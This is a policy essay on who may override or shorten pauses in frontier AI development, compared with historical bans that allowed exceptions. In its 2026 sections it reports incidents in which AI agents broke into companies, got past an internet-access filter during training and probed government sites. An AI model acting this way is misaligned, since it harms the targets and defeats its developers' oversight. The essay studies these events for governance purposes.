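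Anthropic justified its 2025 clause by arguing that its own models would add little to the danger if another developer had already released an unsafe one. That is plausible for misuse, since a criminal who can get help from one model gains less from a second. It is much less plausible for a system that might escape its developer's control, because a second such system adds another chance of disaster even if the first is already running.

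In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework. This version dropped the earlier commitment to pause, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Calvin's list of complaints also includes this change. Dropping the commitment gives the company more freedom than any of the clauses in the table could, because a company with no duty to pause doesn't need an exception.

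The case for overriding a developer's own pause is that pausing alone may not make anyone safer. A page from Fudan University summarises Anthropic's argument that a laboratory which stops while its competitors continue will fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. RogerDearnaley gave illustrative numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A careful company might think things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops AI quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely.

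The answer changes if a pause might persuade others to slow down. Add an invented figure of 95% for the chance of a good outcome if everyone slows down, and let q be the chance that one company's pause brings this about. Pausing is better if

0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which requires q to be above about 57%. The company would have to think it more likely than not that its rivals would follow.

The bigger weakness is that the 80% and 60% figures are a company's opinions of itself and its competitors. If two companies each give themselves 80% and the other 60%, both will keep going, and at least one of them is wrong. An outside body would be better placed to compare them.

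A company can also avoid a pause by redefining the danger that would trigger it, which has much the same effect as reclassification. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. An update can make a threshold stricter or clearer, but the company makes it knowing how its latest models perform, so it should also publish how those models would have fared under the old wording.

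### What stopped in the summer and autumn of 2026

"Pause" covered several actions in 2026. A developer can stop training a model, stop internal deployment (use by its own staff), stop testing the model, or delay its release to customers, and it can do any of these without the others.

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal deployment of a model built to work by itself on long tasks. The next day, it announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

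In August, OpenAI paused some of the training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The company explained in its post *Path to Astra* that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

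The September pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause apparently did not cover ordinary answers produced without tools. The Associated Press connected the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, KTVU reports.

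OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This leaves the decision to the company, and outsiders can't judge that decision without knowing what the safeguards are and how well they work.

Anthropic's pauses that summer affected testing and part of its training, while its commercial releases continued. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks. A month earlier it had admitted that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, lists the releases of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

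Unlike the government-ordered suspension in June, none of these pauses took a working model away from customers. No hospital had to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for an exception, so the pauses are little evidence of how either company would treat such a request. Pressure for exceptions would have come from inside the companies, perhaps from a product team with a launch date.

Safety staff may have a better reason for an override, because they often have to run a paused model to find out what is wrong with it. A company should expect such requests and have someone outside the product teams approve and record each use. Otherwise "testing" could gradually grow to include most of the work the pause was meant to stop.

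### Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026

Anthropic announced its longest training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei thinks the industry should slow down, but he still rejects a complete halt to AI development. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever ceased to believe it could be built safely.

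The essay describes several restrictions that news reports tended to merge. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Scripps News correctly connects the six weeks to early training and treats the pause in releases separately.

| Activity | What Anthropic did | What ends the restriction |
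|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it, which pushed back some launches | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited it during further testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |
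| Use of each newly trained frontier model for capabilities research | Will bar it, as an experiment | 14 days pass |
| Smaller-scale internal research | Allowed it to continue | No restriction |

Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay. It wanted more time to guard against theft of its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 further transfers under way, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research would make up for part of the lost time.

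Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while research that continues during the delay makes the next training run more effective. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, favours a much longer pause, and its forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

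Doubts about the delay itself are harder to settle. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. But the newsletter also found that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October described the delay as lasting "more than a month". Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, the newsletter's author accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

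Evaluators inside Anthropic could settle the question. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have staff there with "employee-like access". If one of them recorded the planned start, the actual start and any large training runs in between, and could publish the dates without Anthropic's approval, readers would not have to rely only on the company's word. The evaluator could also record any exceptions executives made during the delay.

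Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by the middle of that month. Amodei hopes to formalise his voluntary steps over time, and the framework would be a good place to say who can shorten a delay.

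### The waiting period and its exceptions

The 14-day wait addresses the danger that each new model will immediately help build a better one, until people can no longer follow what is happening. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

A single wait delays research less than that figure might suggest, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it 2 times as fast. Over 14 days the company then loses 14 × (2 − 1.8) = 2.8 days of unaided research, which it could make up in 1.4 days with the new model. The loss would be much greater if each model were a large improvement on the last. Lifland expects that a 14-day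 wait applied throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Lifland's median estimates are that the proposal would delay automated AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He welcomes the idea but thinks the wait should be even longer.

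The proposed legal wait would have narrow exceptions for safety work, and Anthropic's 14-day rule allows research on alignment, safety and security. These are exemptions rather than overrides, because nobody has to approve each project. They are hard to police because safety research can also improve a model's capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, grew partly out of safety research that Amodei took part in, but it also made chatbots far more useful and commercially valuable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and capabilities work.

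An evaluator could check a sample of the projects that staff labelled as safety work during a pause. If there were 300 such projects, and 6 of the 30 sampled had also made future models more capable, about 60 of the 300 might have done so. The company could then be required to keep the results of projects that did so out of its next training run until the pause was over.

A waiting period that restricts only the use of a new model to improve other AI models needs fewer emergency overrides than an ordinary suspension. A hospital, for example, could use the model to read scans on the first day. A company that asked to skip the wait would usually be asking to develop AI faster, and its main reason would probably be competition with a rival.

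Amodei proposed in June that the government have the power to block releases, and he would also extend that power to training and internal use. He would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards than limit the computing power companies use for research. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. He doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments about risk, given how little is known about measuring it. A limit on computing power would also make exceptions easier to see, because whether a company has exceeded a number is easier to settle than whether a safeguard is good enough.

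OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people. The limit would rise as companies showed they could manage the risks at each level. UA.News notes that Altman and Brockman did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They therefore left open who could let a company exceed the limit.

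### Whether a government could end a company's pause

In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the law to override a developer's restrictions. The dispute, described earlier, was over Claude's terms of use rather than a pause. Axios reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to let the military use Claude without the company's limits. Otherwise the department might label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security. That Friday the government chose the ban, which left the reach of the Act untested.

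The Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and perform them ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may refuse an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years.

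The government's case would be strongest if a developer had stopped serving a model that customers were already using. A defence agency that had bought access before the pause could order the same service again. The developer might reply that its safety conditions are part of its regular terms, as Anthropic could have argued about its limits on surveillance and weapons.

A model that only the developer's staff have used would fit the exception for a company's own use. The government would find it even harder to compel a developer to restart a paused training run, because there is no finished product to order. It might instead require the developer to accept a contract for a new model. In March 2020 President Trump used the Act to direct that General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which it had not made before. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, and a developer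 that had stopped training for safety reasons would be far less willing.

Another order from 2020 is closer to an override of a pause. After Covid-19 outbreaks among workers closed slaughterhouses, Trump gave the agriculture secretary the Act's powers so that meat plants could keep operating. The order didn't direct any named plant to open, yet plants began reopening within days. They faced other pressures too, but the threat of compulsion may have had some effect without being carried out, as in Lohmann's model of the central bank. A developer might likewise end its pause after a call from a minister, and the public would see only a voluntary decision.

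The Act also protects companies from liability for damages from obeying an order. That is fair to a developer forced to run a model it considers dangerous, but people the model harmed might struggle to find anyone to sue. A developer could challenge the order in court, perhaps citing Judge Lin's finding that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's free speech rights. The government's power also depends on Congress, which has to renew most of the Act periodically.

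These powers are poorly suited to ending a safety pause, because the Act bases their use on national defence needs and doesn't require anyone to show that the fault is under control. A statute on AI suspensions could give the override body a narrower power to make a developer restore an existing model to named users who have passed the same tests as any other applicant. It could also require an isolated copy and reimbursement of the developer's costs. It should not let anyone order a developer to resume training, because a training run that takes months would not help a hospital that needs a model this week.

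## What happened to other bans that allowed emergency exceptions

AI overrides are too recent to show what happens when officials grant them year after year, but several older bans give some idea. European governments went on authorising insecticides that harm bees after the European Union had banned them. American presidents have waived nearly all of a ban on military aid to governments that use child soldiers. Since 2025 the US Energy Department has repeatedly stopped old power plants from closing. By contrast, exemptions for methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer, shrank steadily. The US government exempted about half of the projects affected by its pause on funding for risky virus research, then ended the pause after three years.

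### Banned insecticides in the European Union

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that growers often buy as a coating on seeds. The EU restricted three of them in 2013 because of the risk to bees, and banned all outdoor use of the three in 2018. However, Article 53 of its pesticide regulation lets a member state authorise a product for up to 120 days against a danger that "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". The member state has to inform the Commission and the other member states immediately, but it doesn't need their consent.

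The Commission keeps a public database of these authorisations. *Beyond the urgency* (Carisio, Simon Delso and Tosi, 2024) counted 3,173 of them for all kinds of pesticide from 2017 to 2021, between 593 and 660 a year. Of these, 81 were for thiamethoxam and 59 for clothianidin, two of the three restricted neonicotinoids. Governments repeated 37% of the uses in later years for the same crop and pest. They also let 12% of the authorisations run past the legal maximum, including one in Spain that lasted 40 months. Some of the pests had lived in Europe since the early twentieth century, which makes it harder to call them emergencies. One of the three researchers works for a beekeepers' organisation, but the counts come from official records that anyone can check.

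After the 2018 ban, the number of exceptions at first rose significantly, according to PAN Europe (2023), a group that campaigns against pesticides. Its report *Banned pesticides still in use in the EU* counts 236 authorisations for 14 unapproved substances between 2019 and 2022. About 112 of them (47.5%) were for neonicotinoids.

At least some of these authorisations appear to have been justified. In 2020 the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to examine 17 that 11 countries had granted for neonicotinoids on sugar beet. The countries submitted the original applications and their evaluations, and listed every available insecticide and non-chemical method for each pest. EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* reports that all 17 were justified, either because growers had no alternative or because pests might become resistant to the existing ones. PAN Europe objected that EFSA's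 protocol was unsuited to Article 53 and that nobody had proved that alternatives were lacking.

EFSA had been stricter before. It reviewed authorisations that seven countries had granted in 2017, and in February 2020 the Commission barred Romania and Lithuania from repeating some that EFSA did not consider justified, according to Agence Europe's *Bee-killing neonicotinoids*. But EFSA's method assesses only whether the insecticide is needed. It leaves out whatever a country does to limit the risk to bees, according to EFSA's notice on the earlier review, also titled *Neonicotinoids*. Of the five tests proposed earlier for AI overrides, EFSA applied the one on alternatives but not the one that weighs benefit against harm, so every authorisation can pass its review even if the banned insecticide is used again each spring.

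A lawsuit did more to stop the authorisations than any of these reviews. Belgium authorised two neonicotinoid products for sugar beet seeds in October 2018, and more treatments for crops such as carrots and lettuce that December. PAN Europe sued in January 2019, together with another association and a beekeeper, complaining that farmers were buying treated seeds before anyone knew whether the insects would appear.

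In *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (C-162/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 53 is an exception only to the rule that a pesticide needs an authorisation before anyone sells or uses it. A country may therefore permit a product containing a substance that the EU has not approved, but not seed treatments that the EU has expressly prohibited. Because this settled the case, the Court did not answer the Belgian judges' question about whether a danger that is foreseeable, common or even cyclical can count as an emergency.

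The ruling came four years after the lawsuit began. The European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023) reports that at a meeting the following month, several governments warned of severe consequences for sugar beet, maize and sunflower growers. France's highest administrative court then revoked the French derogations for 2021 and 2022 (Conseil d'État, *Neonicotinoids*, 2023). Its Belgian counterpart annulled Belgium's in October 2023, but both decisions came after the treated seeds had been planted.

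PAN Europe's *Why does the EU Commission not act against Romania's unlawful pesticide derogations?* (2024) reports that most countries stopped granting new authorisations after the ruling, but that Romania issued three more for the spring of 2024. The United Kingdom, which had left the EU, allowed emergency use of a banned neonicotinoid within days of the ruling, according to The Wildlife Trusts' *UK government allows 'emergency' use of banned bee-harming pesticide*.

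### Military aid to governments that use child soldiers

The US Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008 bans several kinds of military aid and arms sales to governments that recruit or use child soldiers. The State Department has published a yearly list of those governments since 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The president may waive all or part of the ban for a listed government if that serves the national interest.

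In 2010 the Obama administration exempted four countries from the US ban on military aid to governments that use child soldiers, and assured critics that it would do so only once. It exempted the same four the next year, according to Common Dreams' *For 9th Straight Year, US Grants Waivers to Countries* (2019). Inkstick's *A record number of countries are using child soldiers* (2020) reports that the list of governments subject to the ban grew from six at the start to 14 in 2020.

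The Stimson Center, a think tank that tracks how presidents use the law, found that they had granted waivers in nearly 60% of cases. These waivers let through 95% of the prohibited military assistance, worth more than $1.2 billion (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2017). The Stimson Center's *Data and Trends* reports that waivers over 14 years let through more than $7 billion, about 97% of the prohibited aid and arms sales.

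In 2016, according to WTOP, the president waived the ban for the assistance his administration planned to give and enforced it for assistance it had never planned to give. The 60% figure therefore makes the ban look more effective than it was, because the other 40% includes cases in which the ban blocked no planned assistance.

Congress tried to make waivers harder to grant with a 2018 amendment. The president must first certify to congressional committees that the foreign government is taking effective and continuing steps against the use of child soldiers, according to the Stimson Center's *About CSPA*. In October 2022 President Biden left a record number of listed countries without a waiver, and he gave Russia one only for commercial sales connected with the International Space Station. But Air Force Times' *US cuts military funding to 7 countries for use of child soldiers* (2022) cites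 a Human Rights Watch estimate that more than $230 million would still go to countries with child soldiers over the next year. The 14-year totals can't show whether the amendment worked, because they combine the years before and after it.

The duty to report has weakened recently. The State Department released its 2025 list, due by 30 June of that year, on 19 February 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker*. The waiver decisions, due by 30 September 2025, came even later. A 2026 State Department notice waives part of the ban under authority the president had delegated the previous August. A president who delegates a waiver doesn't have to sign it himself, which removes some of the embarrassment that might discourage him from allowing it.

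The ban has probably had some effect in a few places. An opinion article on Common Dreams (2022) contrasts the usual waivers with Congo, whose government adopted a plan to stop recruiting children. In the following decade, the United Nations documented only a few cases involving Congolese government forces.

### Power plants that may not close

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Department order power plants to run in an emergency. The department had issued such orders for storms, heatwaves and similar events. In May 2025 it also began ordering plants to stay open when their owners were about to shut them down. According to Utility Dive, it had never done this in its nearly 50-year history.

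Those orders override owners' decisions to retire the plants, rather than a ban on running them, so they resemble a government forcing a developer to end its own pause. Canary Media reports that state regulators, utilities and grid operators had already judged the plants unnecessary and spent years planning for their retirement.

The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 51 numbered orders up to 13 November. All but two fall into one of two groups:

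| | Orders for short emergencies | Orders to keep closing plants open |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 28 | 21, covering seven plants |
| Who asked | A grid operator or power company, every time | The list mentions no request |
| Length | One to nine days | About 90 days |
| Renewals | The department extended eight of them once, and all ended within three weeks | 20 of the 21 renewed an earlier order |

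The two other orders concern a power company in Guam and a generating unit in Maryland. The table also leaves out orders for Puerto Rico that the department first issued in 2025 and keeps renewing.

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan has the longest series of stay-open orders. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025. The department issued the first order eight days earlier and the seventh in November 2026. The seventh order runs until 12 February 2027, by which time the declared emergency will have lasted almost 21 months. On 13 November 2026, orders covered all seven plants.

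The department's reasons could justify any number of renewals. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-22* (2026), which renewed the Campbell order in May, relies on "well-documented year-round resource adequacy concerns", meaning that the region may not have enough generating capacity. A heatwave would justify an order for only a few days, but a forecast shortage can last until someone builds new plants, and a company may be slower to build them if the old ones have to stay open.

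*Energy Secretary Saves Midwest from Losing Critical Coal Generation* (2026), in which the Department of Energy defends its own stay-open orders, states that Campbell ran daily during a winter storm and that keeping coal plants open had probably saved hundreds of lives. IEEFA (2026), an energy finance research institute, found that many of the units had rarely generated power. It also reports the owner's estimate that keeping Campbell open for ten months had cost at least $185 million. Canary Media reports that the Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes the orders, put the cost of all of them at roughly $430 million by 6 August. Canary Media expects electricity customers to pay most of it.

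Several states and environmental groups have gone to court, arguing that section 202(c) covers only "imminent and unexpected shortfalls", Utility Dive reports. Executives at Consumers Energy expect the orders to continue for the rest of the Trump administration.

### Methyl bromide

Growers use methyl bromide to fumigate soil before planting crops such as tomatoes. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the treaty's parties agreed to exempt. A use qualifies for a critical use exemption if losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

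A government needs the other parties' approval for one of these exemptions. A user applies to its own government, which nominates the use and an amount. An expert committee evaluates the nomination, the parties authorise a quantity, and the national regulator then allows production up to that quantity. Each round takes up to three years.

EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* gives the American figures as percentages of the amount the country consumed in 1991, which was about 25,500 tonnes:

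| Year | Parties authorised | Authorised amount in tonnes (rounded) | United States had requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 37% | 9,400 | 39% |
| 2006 | 32% | 8,200 | 35% |
| 2007 | 26% | 6,600 | 29% |
| 2008 | 21% | 5,400 | 23% |
| 2009 | 16.7% | 4,300 | 19.5% |

The authorised amount fell by more than half in four years. The parties never cut a request by more than three percentage points, so the amount fell mostly because the United States asked for less. Officials may have asked for less because they expected other governments to question a larger request, much as Lohmann's central banker gives way before anyone overrules her. Growers may instead have found substitutes, and the figures fit both explanations.

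The first exemptions were also generous. According to PANNA, another group that campaigns against pesticides, American use had fallen to 30% of the 1991 level by 2002, so the 37% authorised for 2005 allowed growers to use more than they had three years earlier. Industrialised countries received exemptions for 2005 totalling more than 15,000 tonnes, according to Down To Earth (2004).

The phase-out of methyl bromide took much longer than its deadline suggested, but the exemptions dwindled. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Use* lists the last American submission on alternatives in 2014. In 2024 the parties were still deciding on exemptions for 2025, and *Decision XXXVI/8* records "significant reductions" in many countries' requests.

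Two other routes avoid the yearly negotiation. According to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*, a country may use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency. That is less than 0.5% of what the United States received for 2009. Quarantine treatments, which stop pests from travelling with traded goods, are exempt from the phase-out. Countries have to report these uses but not reduce them, so fumigators have a reason to describe ordinary treatments as quarantine ones.

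### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments can make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH funded much of the affected work, so its director decided which of his own agency's projects could continue.

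HHS, the US health department, reported that NIH initially identified 18 projects covered by the pause. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins told the New York Times that it had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them had received exceptions. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* relays these figures. The 48% exception rate seems high, but it covers only ten projects, and there may have been good health grounds for exempting research on influenza and MERS, which were infecting people at the time.

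The exceptions did not need to last for years, because the pause was to last only until the government had reviewed the risks and adopted a new policy on this research. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017.

The figure of ten leaves out research that officials decided the pause had never covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that NIH managers referred one such project to an internal committee in 2016. EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, wanted to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses with each other and with MERS, and test whether the resulting viruses could infect cells. The committee and the managers concluded that the pause didn't apply.

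U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, and the committee may have applied the definition correctly. But the pause covered experiments that officials could "reasonably" expect to make a virus more dangerous, so whether an experiment was covered depended on a prediction. A regulator that suspends AI models "likely to" help attackers could reclassify models in the same way.

### Comparing the five records

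| | Who granted exceptions | Limit on total quantity | Whether renewal became harder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neonicotinoids | Each national government | None | On paper, through duties to look for alternatives | Exceptions continued until a court ruled them illegal |
| Child soldiers | The president, later a delegate | None | On paper, since 2018 | About 97% of prohibited aid and sales went ahead |
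| Power plants | The Energy Department | None | No | Orders still covered all seven plants in November 2026 |
| Methyl bromide | The parties to the treaty together | Tonnes per year | Governments had to make a new case in each round | The US amount more than halved in four years |
| Gain-of-function | The heads of funding agencies | None | No known rule | 10 of 21 projects continued until the pause ended |

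Methyl bromide is the only case in which a government had to persuade others to grant it an exception, and the only one with a limit on the total. In the other cases, the official who decided either wanted the activity to continue or answered to people who did, and only the official's own judgment kept exceptions from accumulating.

Time limits alone did little to prevent repeated exceptions. European governments could authorise an insecticide for 120 days, let the authorisation lapse after sowing and grant it again the next year. The Energy Department signs a new order every 90 days. Repeat applicants for unapproved pesticides were supposed to show that they had limited their use and were looking for a permanent solution, but Carisio and colleagues found that Austria, Belgium, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovenia granted more than half of their authorisations through renewals. The United Kingdom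 allows a maximum of three.

### Whether publication restrained anyone

For pesticides, military aid and power plants, the government published lists of exceptions that outsiders could count, and it went on granting exceptions for years. Supporters of transparency sometimes assume that officials will grant fewer exceptions if they have to publish them, but these cases give little support to that claim.

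Some of the reporting came too late to be a fair test. PAN Europe found that a Spanish authorisation for January to April 2019 did not appear in the EU's register until December of that year. But late reporting can't explain what happened with the power plants, because the department's public list gives the dates and recipients of each order.

Publicity deters officials only if the people whose opinion they care about disapprove. The Energy Department announces its stay-open orders in press releases that credit President Trump with saving coal plants, so publication rewards the officials who issue them. Waivers for military allies may please the defence officials and arms companies who follow them most closely, and an agriculture minister who authorises an insecticide can expect thanks from sugar beet growers.

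The virus research pause is also evidence against a simple link between reporting and restraint, because exceptions stayed few even though no count was regularly published. American reactor notices became rarer while the regulator was publishing them, but they also come with risk limits and last only days, so publication may not explain the decline.

Publication mattered more when someone outside could act on it. The Belgian beekeeper had to know about an authorisation before he could sue over it. The Commission barred Romania and Lithuania from repeating some authorisations after EFSA had examined them, and Congress tightened the rules on child-soldier waivers after years of published figures. The court ruling stopped most of the insecticide authorisations. The effect of Congress's amendment is much less certain, perhaps because the president still certifies that he has met its condition.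 A reporting duty is therefore worth having mainly because it informs a court, a legislature or another body that can refuse an exception.

### Limits of the comparison

Five cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and they were chosen because their exceptions left records. Unused powers, such as those that let governments overrule their central banks, leave few records, so the selection probably makes exceptions look more common than they are.

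The numbers also measure different things. An authorisation may cover one field or a whole country's sugar beet, and a waiver may cover a training course or a sale of aircraft. Depending on the ban, a mistaken exception might harm bees, keep children serving as soldiers for longer or release a dangerous virus, so a 48% exception rate could be too high for viruses but unremarkable for insecticides.

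Nobody knows what would have happened without the exceptions. Congress might have rejected a ban on aid to governments with child soldiers if the president could not waive it. Sugar beet growers without coated seeds might have sprayed other insecticides that also kill bees. If Campbell had closed, the region might have had blackouts in the winter storm, or other plants might have supplied the power at a lower price. Methyl bromide use may have fallen because of the yearly limit, the outside approval or the search for substitutes, which all operated at once.

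### What carries over to AI

The distinction in the Court of Justice's ruling would suit an AI statute. The statute could let a regulator override a suspension if a model has merely missed a compulsory assessment, but not if testers have found a fault that makes even a narrow override unsafe. The legislature should write this distinction into the law at the start, because an AI override might last four weeks and a court ruling after four years would come too late to stop it.

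The power plant orders show the risk of granting exceptions for emergencies that have no natural end. A hospital that lacks night staff until a certain Monday needs an override only until then, but one that cites "a national shortage of radiologists" could make the same request every month for ten years. Each AI override should specify the event that will end the need, and a general shortage should lead to a change in the suspension itself.

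The argument for acting early is weaker for AI than for seeds or power plants. Growers have to buy coated seeds before they know whether the insects will come, and a company can't quickly reopen a plant after dismissing the workers and starting demolition. A suspended model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can restore it within hours, so a regulator can leave it off until the emergency begins. A hospital that fears an emergency could install an isolated copy, have an outsider test it, and keep it locked until the regulator issues a key.

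A falling limit on total use could also work for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers. In the invented regulator's report, overrides accounted for 9.5% of the model's earlier queries and reclassified users for 6%. Suppose the regulator set a combined limit of 16% for the first month and lowered it by four percentage points each month. Both groups would have to fit within 12% in the second month, so relabelling a user would no longer make room for more queries. The office software users would be the obvious ones to cut, since none of them has shown an urgent need.

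Patients may die if such a limit causes a hospital to lose its model. Methyl bromide exemptions mostly avoided this danger, because growers who received less fumigant lost only money. The regulator could hold back one percentage point for new emergencies, much as the treaty sets aside 20 tonnes, and the tribunal could raise the limit if it published its reasons. But the treaty's rounds of up to three years would be too slow for AI, so the tribunal would have to decide within days.

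The limit would be easier to check than the rules on pesticides. Carisio and colleagues note that only a few EU countries report when and where farmers apply emergency pesticides. A developer, by contrast, can count every query on its own servers. A limit on quantity means much less for copies outside those servers. Fumigant can be used only once, but a stolen copy of a model can run for years and be copied any number of times, and no expiry date or court ruling will recover it.
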